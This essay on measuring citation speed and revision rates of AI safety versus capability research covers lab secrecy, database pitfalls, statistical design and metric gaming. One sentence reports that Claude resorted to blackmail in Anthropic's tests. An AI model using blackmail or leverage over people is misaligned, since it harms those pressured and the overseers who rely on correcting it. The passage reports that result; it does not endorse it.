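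The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of how much they matter. METR based its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) partly on a report with five passages that the public version lacked, and even a short passage can contain a figure that a conclusion depends on. METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and found that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Such a statement from an evaluator is more useful to an analyst than a count of redactions.

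More work may take this form. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that information and publish their evidence and conclusions about risk. This should increase outside testing, but it will also produce more findings that only a few people can test.

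### Results that stay private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of AI alignment, was unusually explicit about keeping its research private. It announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit (MIRI, 2018).

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim a powerful system at a goal, and it couldn't predict what the answers would be good for. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors never exceed what the user expects. This makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster, and MIRI thought such results should spread as widely as possible. But the answers might instead resemble probability theory, which helped researchers invent modern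 machine learning, and then publishing them could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Because it can take years to learn where an insight leads, MIRI argued for caution and potentially very long delays before publication.

MIRI also had more ordinary reasons not to publish. Writing for outsiders takes time, and MIRI doubted that many people would benefit from half-formed ideas. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely at closed retreats, where they didn't have to consider the consequences of sharing each idea. These self-reports are weak evidence that secrecy produced better research. MIRI turned toward policy work and public outreach in 2024, but outsiders still can't count or judge the results it never released.

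Much of the evidence about the large companies comes from personal accounts. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said the approval process had become more demanding over several years, especially for work that identified a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee recalled that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superhuman systems, had mostly been free to publish. OpenAI has since disbanded that team.

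Two Anthropic researchers gave accounts that largely agree. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that some work stayed internal. The other said in 2025 that researchers were generally very free to publish and that teams weighed a result's usefulness against the effort of writing it up. The sources for both companies were few and mostly anonymous. Their accounts are good evidence that both companies have unpublished safety results, but we can't estimate how many from them.

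### Why organizations withhold results, and the case against it

Most unpublished safety work may be unpublished because writing it up takes too much time. A team that has learned what it needed from an experiment can spend the next month preparing a paper or running another experiment. Many of the unpublished results will be small improvements or failed attempts, but they would still be useful to outsiders, who may otherwise unknowingly repeat the same experiments.

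Misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy. If red-teamers find a reliable way around a model's safeguards, a detailed paper could help attackers before the company fixes the problem. Wasil and colleagues add that a company can release a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. They also argue that unrestricted publication helps the least cautious developers most, because these developers gain new capabilities without adopting the precautions.

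That argument applies better to capability research than to a method whose main use is to make models safer. If a company keeps such a method private for a year and a rival releases an unsafe model in the meantime, publishing it afterward is too late to help with that release. Wasil and colleagues recognize that secrecy can prevent outside researchers from finding flaws, and recommend that companies review the risks of each publication instead of applying one rule to all of them.

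A company may withhold even harmless results for commercial advantage. Customers want reliable models, so a company might treat a good safety method as a selling point and keep it from competitors. But publishing attracts investors and talented researchers, as Wasil and colleagues point out. A company that weighs these interests may publish work that makes it look impressive while withholding anything that would help a rival.

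Concern for reputation can also keep research unpublished. Researchers claimed in the *Financial Times* report, summarized in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. It had also reportedly held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Work on a competitor's weaknesses can be safety research, and OpenAI's users would have had an interest in seeing it. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* also cites unfavorable comparisons with competitors as a reason some papers were never published.

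Companies that publish bad news about their own models can suffer for it. When Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in tests, some of the press coverage was hostile, and at least one reader complained that the company was being punished for its openness. If such coverage discourages other companies from publishing, the public record will omit some unfavorable results. Revision histories would also be misleading, because a company that finds a serious flaw in a private result doesn't have to publish a correction.

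### Secrecy in capability research

An estimate that allows for hidden safety work should also allow for hidden capability research. Companies keep much of that research private too, often for stronger commercial reasons. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 statement by Anthropic that it rarely published capability research because it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress. They also cite an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that the industry's culture of open publication might have to end.

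In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. According to Slashdot's excerpt, a current DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Anthropic attributed a jump in its Mythos models' abilities to human research, but said this was the evidence it was least able to support publicly, because it couldn't share the details.

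How unpublished work affects a comparison of citation times depends on what each organization holds back. DeepMind's reported embargo applies to papers it considers strategic, which other researchers might have cited within weeks. MIRI kept back many ideas that it considered too unfinished to help most readers, and those might have waited years for a citation. The published record looks slower than the complete one would if it lacks papers that would have been cited quickly, and faster if it lacks work that would have been cited late. Safety and capability research probably both lose some of each, and the errors may not cancel out.

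An invented example shows how large the resulting uncertainty can be. Suppose organizations withhold 30% of safety results and 60% of capability results. Of the published results, 70% in safety and 80% in capability are cited within six months. We want to know what the shares cited within six months would have been if organizations had published every result.

| | Safety | Capability |
|---|---|---|
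| Published, as a share of all results | 70% | 40% |
| Published and cited promptly, as a share of all results | 70% × 70% = 49% | 40% × 80% = 32% |
| Withheld, as a share of all results | 30% | 60% |
| Total if none of the withheld results would have been cited promptly | 49% | 32% |
| Total if all of them would have been | 49% + 30% = 79% | 32% + 60% = 92% |

If all results were published, the share cited promptly would be between 49% and 79% for safety and between 32% and 92% for capability. Capability is ten percentage points ahead among published papers, but the two ranges overlap so much that either field could have the higher share overall. The ranking could reverse even without an extreme assumption. If 80% of the withheld safety results and 60% of the withheld capability results would have been cited promptly, the totals would be 73% for safety and 68% for capability.

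The width of each range is the share of results withheld. If both fields withheld the same share, we could be sure that capability was ahead only if that share was below about 9%. At 5%, for example, safety would be between 66.5% and 71.5% and capability between 76% and 81%. We don't know the real shares, but the policies described above make it hard to believe that the leading companies withhold so little.

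These ranges apply to a comparison of everything the two fields produce. A narrower claim that published safety papers are cited more slowly than published capability papers requires no guess about private work. It would be useful to the funder, since she pays for published papers. She would learn less from it about whether AI companies use safety research, because they can use their own unpublished results without leaving a public trace, unless a system card mentions them.

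### Action without a paper

Results can also travel between organizations privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for leading AI companies to share some safety information, though the full text of the agreement isn't public. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, which probably helps companies in the same city more than those on another continent. A rival could therefore adopt a safety method before any paper about it exists.

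Labs can announce important findings without a paper, as Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI did in a joint statement on 5 December 2026. They said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was security research rather than AI safety research, because the flaws were in cryptography.

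The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that the weaknesses don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

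Neither company is publishing its methods, so there is no paper to cite. They are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. In the embargo example, an analyst who knew when the result was finished could work out the full eight months, but that isn't possible here. Other researchers can cite the joint statement, but a citation would show only that they had noticed the announcement.

The government's response is evidence that officials took the warning seriously. It doesn't show that anyone outside the companies has used the methods, and the statement doesn't describe any independent test of them. Two teams separately found weaknesses, which is reassuring, but they may not have found the same ones.

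Secrecy may protect the public only for a while, since other laboratories could make similar discoveries. The two companies acknowledge this and argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. That is a good reason to withhold the methods during the transition to the new standards, but it weakens as more systems adopt them.

Anthropic has also recently published papers on lattice cryptography, which it describes as unrelated to the weaknesses. Measuring the uptake of its cryptography research by time to first citation would include those papers but miss the discoveries that led governments and companies to change their plans.

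## How to compare safety and capability research fairly

A study of public records can test the hypothesis only for published work. Even there, choices about how to compare safety and capability research could reverse the answer, so the analyst should justify each choice before seeing any results.

### Choosing and labelling the papers

An analyst starting in December 2026 could take preprints whose v1 appeared between January and June 2025 in arXiv's categories for machine learning, language processing and artificial intelligence, and follow each for 12 months. The last 12-month period ends in June 2026, which leaves about five months for the latest citations to be added to databases. Miura and Sakata allowed about four months, assuming that a copy of OpenAlex from 1 May covered most of the previous year.

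A researcher comparing safety and capability papers has to take the list of papers from arXiv, because a citation database may leave out uncited ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a collection of AI papers built from citations and index listings, and warns that a preprint nobody has cited may be missing from both sources. Losing such papers would make both groups appear to be cited sooner than they are, and the effect would be larger for the slower group.

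A language model then reads each title and abstract and applies two definitions of safety research, such as Silva's narrow one and ETO's broad one. If the result holds under only one definition, readers need to know which. Papers on learning from human feedback get their own label, so the analyst can count them as safety, capability or neither.

Capability research needs a definition too, because many AI papers are about neither safety nor capability. For example, a paper that uses an existing model to predict crop yields doesn't make any AI system more capable. For each month and category, the analyst draws equal numbers of safety and capability papers. This keeps a fast-moving category such as language processing from making up more of one group than the other.

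Two people should also label 400 of the papers by hand without seeing the model's labels. If safety papers made up 5% of the papers, a random 400 would contain only about 20 of them, so half of the sample should be papers that the model labelled as safety. Alsudais similarly tested a program that detects research groups listed as authors, using 250 papers chosen to include extra examples of the rare type.

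Simple agreement between the two people can be misleading. If each applied the safety label to a random 5% of papers, they would still agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the balanced sample, chance agreement is about 50%, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. In a random sample, 90% agreement would be slightly worse than chance. For both definitions, the analyst should report kappa between the two people and between the model and the people.

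### Starting and stopping the clock

Time to first citation runs from the date of v1, when outside readers could first cite the paper. This date is easy to get wrong. Beckenbach (2025), in *created timestamp in OAI-PMH*, reported that the "created" date in one of arXiv's data formats belonged to the latest version. For one paper, that date was in June 2025, although v1 had appeared in 2021. arXiv's staff replied that a different format, arXivRaw, gives the date of every version. An analyst who used the "created" date would start counting too late for every revised paper, which would shorten the measured times most for whichever group revises more.

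Time to first citation is measured to the first citation from a paper that shares no author with the cited one. Comparing author identifiers can mistake a self-citation for an outside citation, because one person may have several profiles. Borrego and Urbano found the economist Claudia Goldin's publications spread over three OpenAlex profiles. Comparing names catches this, but it can mistake an outside citation for a self-citation when two researchers have the same name. The analyst should check the doubtful cases by hand.

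She then repeats the analysis, counting only citations from outside the safety community. A citing paper qualifies if neither definition labels it as safety and none of its authors posted a safety paper in the previous three years. A safety paper cited by another safety paper on day 60 stays under observation until a qualifying paper cites it or its 12 months end.

This second measure puts safety papers at a disadvantage because it excludes citations from their closest colleagues but counts such citations for capability papers. To correct for this, the analyst can pick a capability topic of similar size, such as image generation, and measure how long its papers take to receive their first citation from outside that topic. If safety papers and image generation papers both take seven months to receive an outside citation, the safety community is no more isolated than an ordinary specialty.

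### Which citation database to use

Web of Science and Scopus are poor choices for preprints because neither adds citations of a preprint to the total for its published version. *Open, but Uncounted* (Donner, 2026) found at least 390,000 Web of Science publications missing a combined 1.1 million citations for this reason. OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar all try to combine versions, but they have different weaknesses.

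| | OpenAlex | Semantic Scholar | Google Scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most recent arXiv preprints, but many records lack references | More than 50 sources, including arXiv and its own web crawler | The broadest, but nobody outside Google can see how it selects works |
| Dates | The earliest on record, which can be badly wrong | A publication date, which may belong to a later version | Usually only a year |
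| Versions | Meant to form one record, but sometimes split | An arXiv number often leads straight to the published paper | Combined in one entry |
| Repeatable? | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, if the analyst saves the data | No, because counts shift over time and between searches |

The Semantic Scholar column draws on *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) and *PreprintResolver* (Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich, 2023). *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of a Brazilian AI conference, describes the problems with Google Scholar's selection and shifting counts.

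Miura and Sakata matched 97.4% of arXiv preprints to OpenAlex records, but Miura (2025) reported in November that about 24% of arXiv's computer science papers were missing. Most of the missing records dated from 2007 to 2021, before arXiv gave its papers DOIs, so preprints from 2025 should be less affected. The analyst still has to look up every paper in her sample. According to OpenAlex's help page *Citations*, the database drops any reference to a work it doesn't contain, so a missing preprint would look uncited however often it had been cited.

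A citation can also be missing because the database has no reference list for the citing paper. *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata* found that OpenAlex more often lacks references for articles from less prestigious institutions and lower-impact journals. If newcomers at small universities are often the first to cite safety papers, these gaps would make safety papers seem to get their first citation later than they did.

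Publication dates cause more trouble. OpenAlex uses the earliest date it has for a work, according to its help page *Why is the date field wrong and how can I fix it*. But Srivatsa (2025), in *Older works referencing newer works*, noticed that a 2020 article seemed to cite a paper from 2025, which was actually the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Other users traced the error to a preprint server that had registered copies of the paper under their upload dates. OpenAlex showed fewer than 7,000 citations for the paper, while Google Scholar showed more than 200,000.

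Dates of citing papers can be wrong too. Billy (2025), in *Publications on Jan 1*, counted about 1.6 million works in OpenAlex dated 1 January 2024, compared with around 20,000 on each of the next four days, probably because some publishers supply only a year. This can make a citation seem earlier than it was. If a preprint appears in March 2025 and a journal article first cites it in August 2026, but OpenAlex dates the article to 1 January 2026, the preprint will seem to have been cited within its 12-month window. This error is hard to notice because the citation looks ordinary. The error is easy to spot if the citing article came out in October 2025, because its date would become 1 January 2025, before the preprint existed.

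OpenAlex tries to match separate copies of a work into one record, as its page *Locations* explains. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article that was still split across two records, one with 3,729 citations and the other with 66,550. An analyst can search for split records by comparing first authors and titles. Miura and Sakata used this method to link 556,639 preprints to journal articles where the preprint servers' own data lacked the link.

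An analyst should also save one dated copy of the database and use it throughout. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared OpenAlex before and after a major update. For publications from 2018 to 2024, the number of records classed as conference papers fell by 42% between September 2025 and February 2026. Some of these records may only have been reclassified, but two analysts who downloaded their data six months apart could still get different results.

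The best plan is to combine OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. For each sampled paper, the analyst lists every citing work found in either database, dates those on arXiv by their first version (v1), and checks that the dated version of the earliest one contains the reference. In the forum thread *Help*, an OpenAlex user reported thousands of records with more references than the published papers, including an article with 43 in the database and 38 in print. If the reference was added in a later version, the analyst uses that version's date.

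The analyst can check the main data by searching Google Scholar by hand for 100 safety papers and 100 capability papers that look uncited in the other two databases. If Google Scholar shows timely citations for 12 of the safety papers but only four of the capability papers, the main data make safety research look slower than it is.

### What to match, and what to leave alone

Safety and capability papers may differ in ways that affect waiting times but have nothing to do with how readers treat safety research. These differences are confounders, and the analyst should adjust for them. Other differences result from the topic and partly explain why readers respond as they do. These are mediators, and adjusting for them hides some of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

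| Characteristic | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Adjust | Larger teams have more contacts who might cite the paper |
| Authors' earlier record | Adjust, using data from before v1 | Well-known authors get quick citations on any topic |
| Company affiliation | Adjust | Companies have large audiences whatever they publish |
| Topic growth | Report results with and without it | It changes the supply of citing papers, but is also a fact about safety research |
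| Conference acceptance | Leave out of the main analysis | It comes after v1 and may depend on what reviewers think of the topic |

A fair comparison needs to account for team size. In Nane's data, the lead of international teams over single institutions narrowed when the comparison covered only articles with three authors. Alsudais found that single-author papers rose from 11.1% of arXiv submissions in the third quarter of 2025 to 17.0% a year later, so a study that covers more recent papers should compare team sizes within the same month.

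An author's record has to stop the day before v1 is posted. If it includes later citations, a paper's own success will make its authors look more prominent, and adjusting for prominence will remove part of the difference between fast and slow papers.

The first page of a paper is a better source for affiliations than the database. Borrego and Urbano cite a study in which more than 60% of OpenAlex records lacked some or all institutional information. The analyst also shouldn't assume that company papers always have an advantage. In *Eleven Years of BRACIS*, papers with industry co-authors had more citations, but not after the analysis removed a few extreme cases. Time to first citation is less sensitive to such cases, so it may show a smaller advantage for company papers than citation totals do.

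Topic growth is the hardest to classify, because it shortens waits even if readers are no more interested in the papers. An analysis that doesn't adjust for growth shows how long safety papers actually wait. Adjusting for growth estimates how long they would wait if their topic were growing as fast as the capability topics, which is closer to a measure of readers' interest. The analyst should measure growth over the year before v1, since later growth may partly result from the papers under study.

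Adjusting for acceptance can hide a gap in early citation rates between safety and capability papers. Suppose conferences accept 30% of safety papers and 50% of capability papers, and in both groups 80% of accepted papers and 40% of rejected ones are cited within six months. Overall, 52% of safety papers and 60% of capability papers would be cited in that time, but the gap disappears when accepted and rejected papers are compared separately.

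| | Accepted papers cited | Rejected papers cited | All papers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 80% | 40% | 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52% |
| Capability | 80% | 40% | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% |

Safety papers are eight points behind overall, but the gap disappears when an analyst compares accepted papers only with accepted papers and rejected papers only with rejected ones. The whole gap therefore comes from the conferences' decisions. It is part of what the study should detect if reviewers undervalue safety research, but it isn't evidence of neglect if the rejected safety papers were weaker. Citation data can't show which explanation is right, though independent experts could help by scoring a sample of the papers without knowing which were accepted.

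Many papers receive their first citation before the conference decides whether to accept them, so acceptance can't have caused that citation. An analyst studying the effect of acceptance should count a paper as accepted only from the date of the decision.

### Fitting the model

The main analysis is a Cox regression, which estimates the hazard ratio between safety and capability papers. The analyst fits it first with only the month and category, then adds team size, author record and affiliation, and finally topic growth. Publishing all three results lets readers see which adjustment changes the answer. The analyst should also account for teams with several papers in the sample, because ten papers from one laboratory provide less information than ten from separate groups.

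To check whether the ratio stays roughly constant as papers age, the analyst compares the model's predicted first citations with the actual ones. Suppose the estimated ratio is 0.8. At an age when half of the uncited papers are about safety, the model predicts that 44% of the next first citations will go to safety papers (0.8 ÷ 1.8). If safety papers get more than their predicted share in the first three months and less later, the ratio isn't constant. The differences between actual and predicted values are called Schoenfeld residuals, and most statistical software can plot them against age. If they show a trend, the analyst should report separate ratios for, say, months 1–3, 4–6 and 7–12.

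### How many papers the study needs

A study's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For a Cox regression, power depends on the number of first citations, since papers that stay uncited add little information. The usual formula for 80% power at the 5% significance level is:

first citations needed = (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ (p × (1 − p) × (ln HR)²)

To compare how soon safety and capability papers are first cited, a study needs (1.960 + 0.842)² ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)(ln *HR*)²] first citations, where *p* is the share of papers that are about safety, *HR* is the hazard ratio and ln is the natural logarithm. The value 1.960 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from 80% power. With two equal groups and a hazard ratio of 0.8, the study needs 7.85 ÷ (0.25 × 0.0498), or about 631, first citations. If 80% of papers are cited within the 12 months, that requires about 790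 papers, or 395 in each group.

| Hazard ratio to detect | First citations needed | Papers if 80% are cited | Papers if 50% are cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,829 | 3,537 | 5,658 |
| 0.8 | 631 | 789 | 1,262 |
| 0.7 | 247 | 309 | 494 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 83 | 132 |

The last column matters for the time to first citation from outside the safety community, because fewer papers will have such a citation. A study with just enough papers for the main analysis will probably have too few for this one.

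If safety papers are scarce, extra capability papers can partly make up for the shortage. With four capability papers for every safety paper, *p* is 0.2 and the study needs about 986 first citations. Getting that many requires about 1,233 papers, of which only 247 have to be about safety.

Labelling mistakes raise the number of first citations needed. If one in five papers in the safety group is really a capability paper, a true ratio of 0.8 will look like about 0.84, and detecting that takes about 1,033 first citations.

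The funder's thirty papers are far too few for this comparison. Together with thirty capability papers, they would produce about 48 first citations, enough to detect only a ratio below about 0.45. She can learn more from a large study of the whole field than from comparing these papers' times to first citation.

### Comparing revisions

For revisions, the analyst calculates the share of preprints in each group with a new version within 12 months of v1. She compares v1 with each later version from that period and sorts the changes into two kinds. The first kind changes a claim or result, such as a different main figure, a stronger or weaker conclusion, or a new experiment that alters the findings. The second kind is everything else, from added references to clearer wording. Software can mark the changed sentences, but two people should classify the changes, and they should check the tables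 too.

She also marks uploads that probably followed a conference's decision. Suppose the 395 safety preprints produce these counts, with each paper entered once under its most important revision:

| | Changed claim or result | Other changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Upload followed acceptance | 12 | 83 |
| Other upload | 20 | 40 |

Of the 395 papers, 155 (39%) were revised, but only 32 (8%) changed a claim or result. The 12 changes that came with conference acceptance still count, since reviewers may have found a real error, but reporting them separately shows how much of the correction depends on conferences.

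arXiv's own records are a weak guide to acceptance. Bloch and colleagues found that 78% of its computer science preprints had no DOI or journal reference for a published version. They searched four databases for 1,000 of these and found a published version for 603. In a check of 100 matches, each paper had at least one plausible result, but three also had a partly wrong one. For AI papers, the analyst should start with the conferences' own lists of accepted papers and use such a tool for the rest.

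The sample is barely large enough for this comparison. The study would need about 430 papers in each group to have 80% power to detect a drop from 10% to 5% in the share of papers with changed results. It would need about 1,350 in each group to detect a drop from 10% to 7%.

### What different results would mean

The table shows four invented outcomes for a study with 395 papers in each group, 631 first citations and 500 citations from outside the safety community. A hazard ratio below 1 means safety papers take longer to be cited. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

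| Outcome | Hazard ratio, any outside author | Hazard ratio, outside the safety community | Changed results: safety and capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower but equally revised | 0.78 (0.67–0.91) | 0.70 (0.59–0.83) | 8% and 8% |
| Faster only inside the community | 1.25 (1.07–1.46) | 0.75 (0.63–0.89) | 8% and 8% |
| No difference | 1.00 (0.86–1.17) | 0.98 (0.82–1.17) | 8% and 8% |
| Equally cited but less revised | 1.00 (0.86–1.17) | 0.98 (0.82–1.17) | 4% and 10% |

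If safety papers take longer to get a first citation but are revised just as often, the first half of the hypothesis holds. Researchers take longer to notice safety results, and the gap is wider among those who don't work on safety. Adjusting for topic growth would probably widen the gap further, because safety research has been growing quickly. The equal revision rates are weaker evidence, because with 395 papers in each group, the true rates could differ by nearly four percentage points, almost half of the 8% revision rate.

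In the second outcome, the safety community cites its own work quickly, but other researchers cite it slowly. An analyst who used only the first clock would conclude that safety research spreads faster than capability research. Before attributing the slow outside citations to isolation, she should check the comparison topic. If image-generation papers also take a long time to be cited outside their topic, the delay is typical of a specialty. If they don't, the people who build AI systems may be overlooking safety results, and a funder could reasonably pay for work that brings those results to them.

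Finding no difference would count against the hypothesis, but it would rule out only differences above a certain size. The interval for any outside author runs from 0.86 to 1.17, which excludes a ratio of 0.8 but not 0.9. The analyst would also have to check whether the ratio drops below 1 after adjusting for growth.

In the fourth outcome, safety papers get attention as quickly as capability papers, but safety authors change their results less than half as often. This supports only the second half of the hypothesis. To find out whether safety papers contain fewer errors or get less checking, researchers would have to rerun the experiments in a random sample of papers from both groups.

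None of the four outcomes shows whether anyone used the results. For 100 randomly chosen papers in each group, the analyst should read the first paper that cites each one and record whether it uses or tests the result or only mentions it. If the first citing paper uses the result for 20% of capability papers but 5% of safety papers, equal times to first citation would wrongly suggest that the field absorbs both equally.

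### How researchers could game the measures

If the funder announced that she would renew projects whose papers receive an outside citation within 90 days, a researcher could ask a friend at another university to cite the paper in his next paper. Excluding citations from papers with a shared author wouldn't catch this. Time to first citation is easier to manipulate than a citation count because a single favor is enough.

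Two groups could also exchange drafts, cite each other and post on the same day, which would give both papers a time to first citation of zero. A researcher could delay posting the first version of a preprint until a colleague's citing paper was ready. AI systems make it easy to produce a minor follow-up paper for somebody else to post.

Citations can even be planted in an article's metadata without appearing in the article itself. Borrego and Urbano describe an investigation of three journals from one publisher in which at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref, a major source of OpenAlex's data, did not appear in the articles. Checking the citing paper reveals these planted citations, but not those made as favors to friends.

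Revision is just as easy to game. If the funder rewarded corrections, authors could post a careless first version and fix it a month later. If she treated corrections as a sign of poor work, authors would have a reason to leave errors in place, which is worse for everyone who relies on the paper.

Honest researchers would adapt too, perhaps by choosing topics that attract quick citations, such as new benchmarks, over theory that few people can use yet. The measures are safer for studying a whole field than for judging individual projects, because researchers gain little by manipulating a field's average.

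Preregistration addresses the analyst's freedom to choose among analyses. With two definitions of safety, two clocks, three databases and three sets of adjustments, she could run 36 analyses. If there were no real difference and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The true figure is lower because the analyses share most of their data, but it is still well above 5%. If she publicly names one main analysis in advance, it will be obvious if she later promotes another with a more exciting result.

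A preregistered plan can't correct a bad definition or a database that misses one group's citations, or stop authors from trading citations. The analyst could also look at the 2025 data before registering, since those papers and their citations are already public. A stronger design would use the 2025 papers as a pilot and register the final plan, with its code, before authors post the preprints that the main study will follow.
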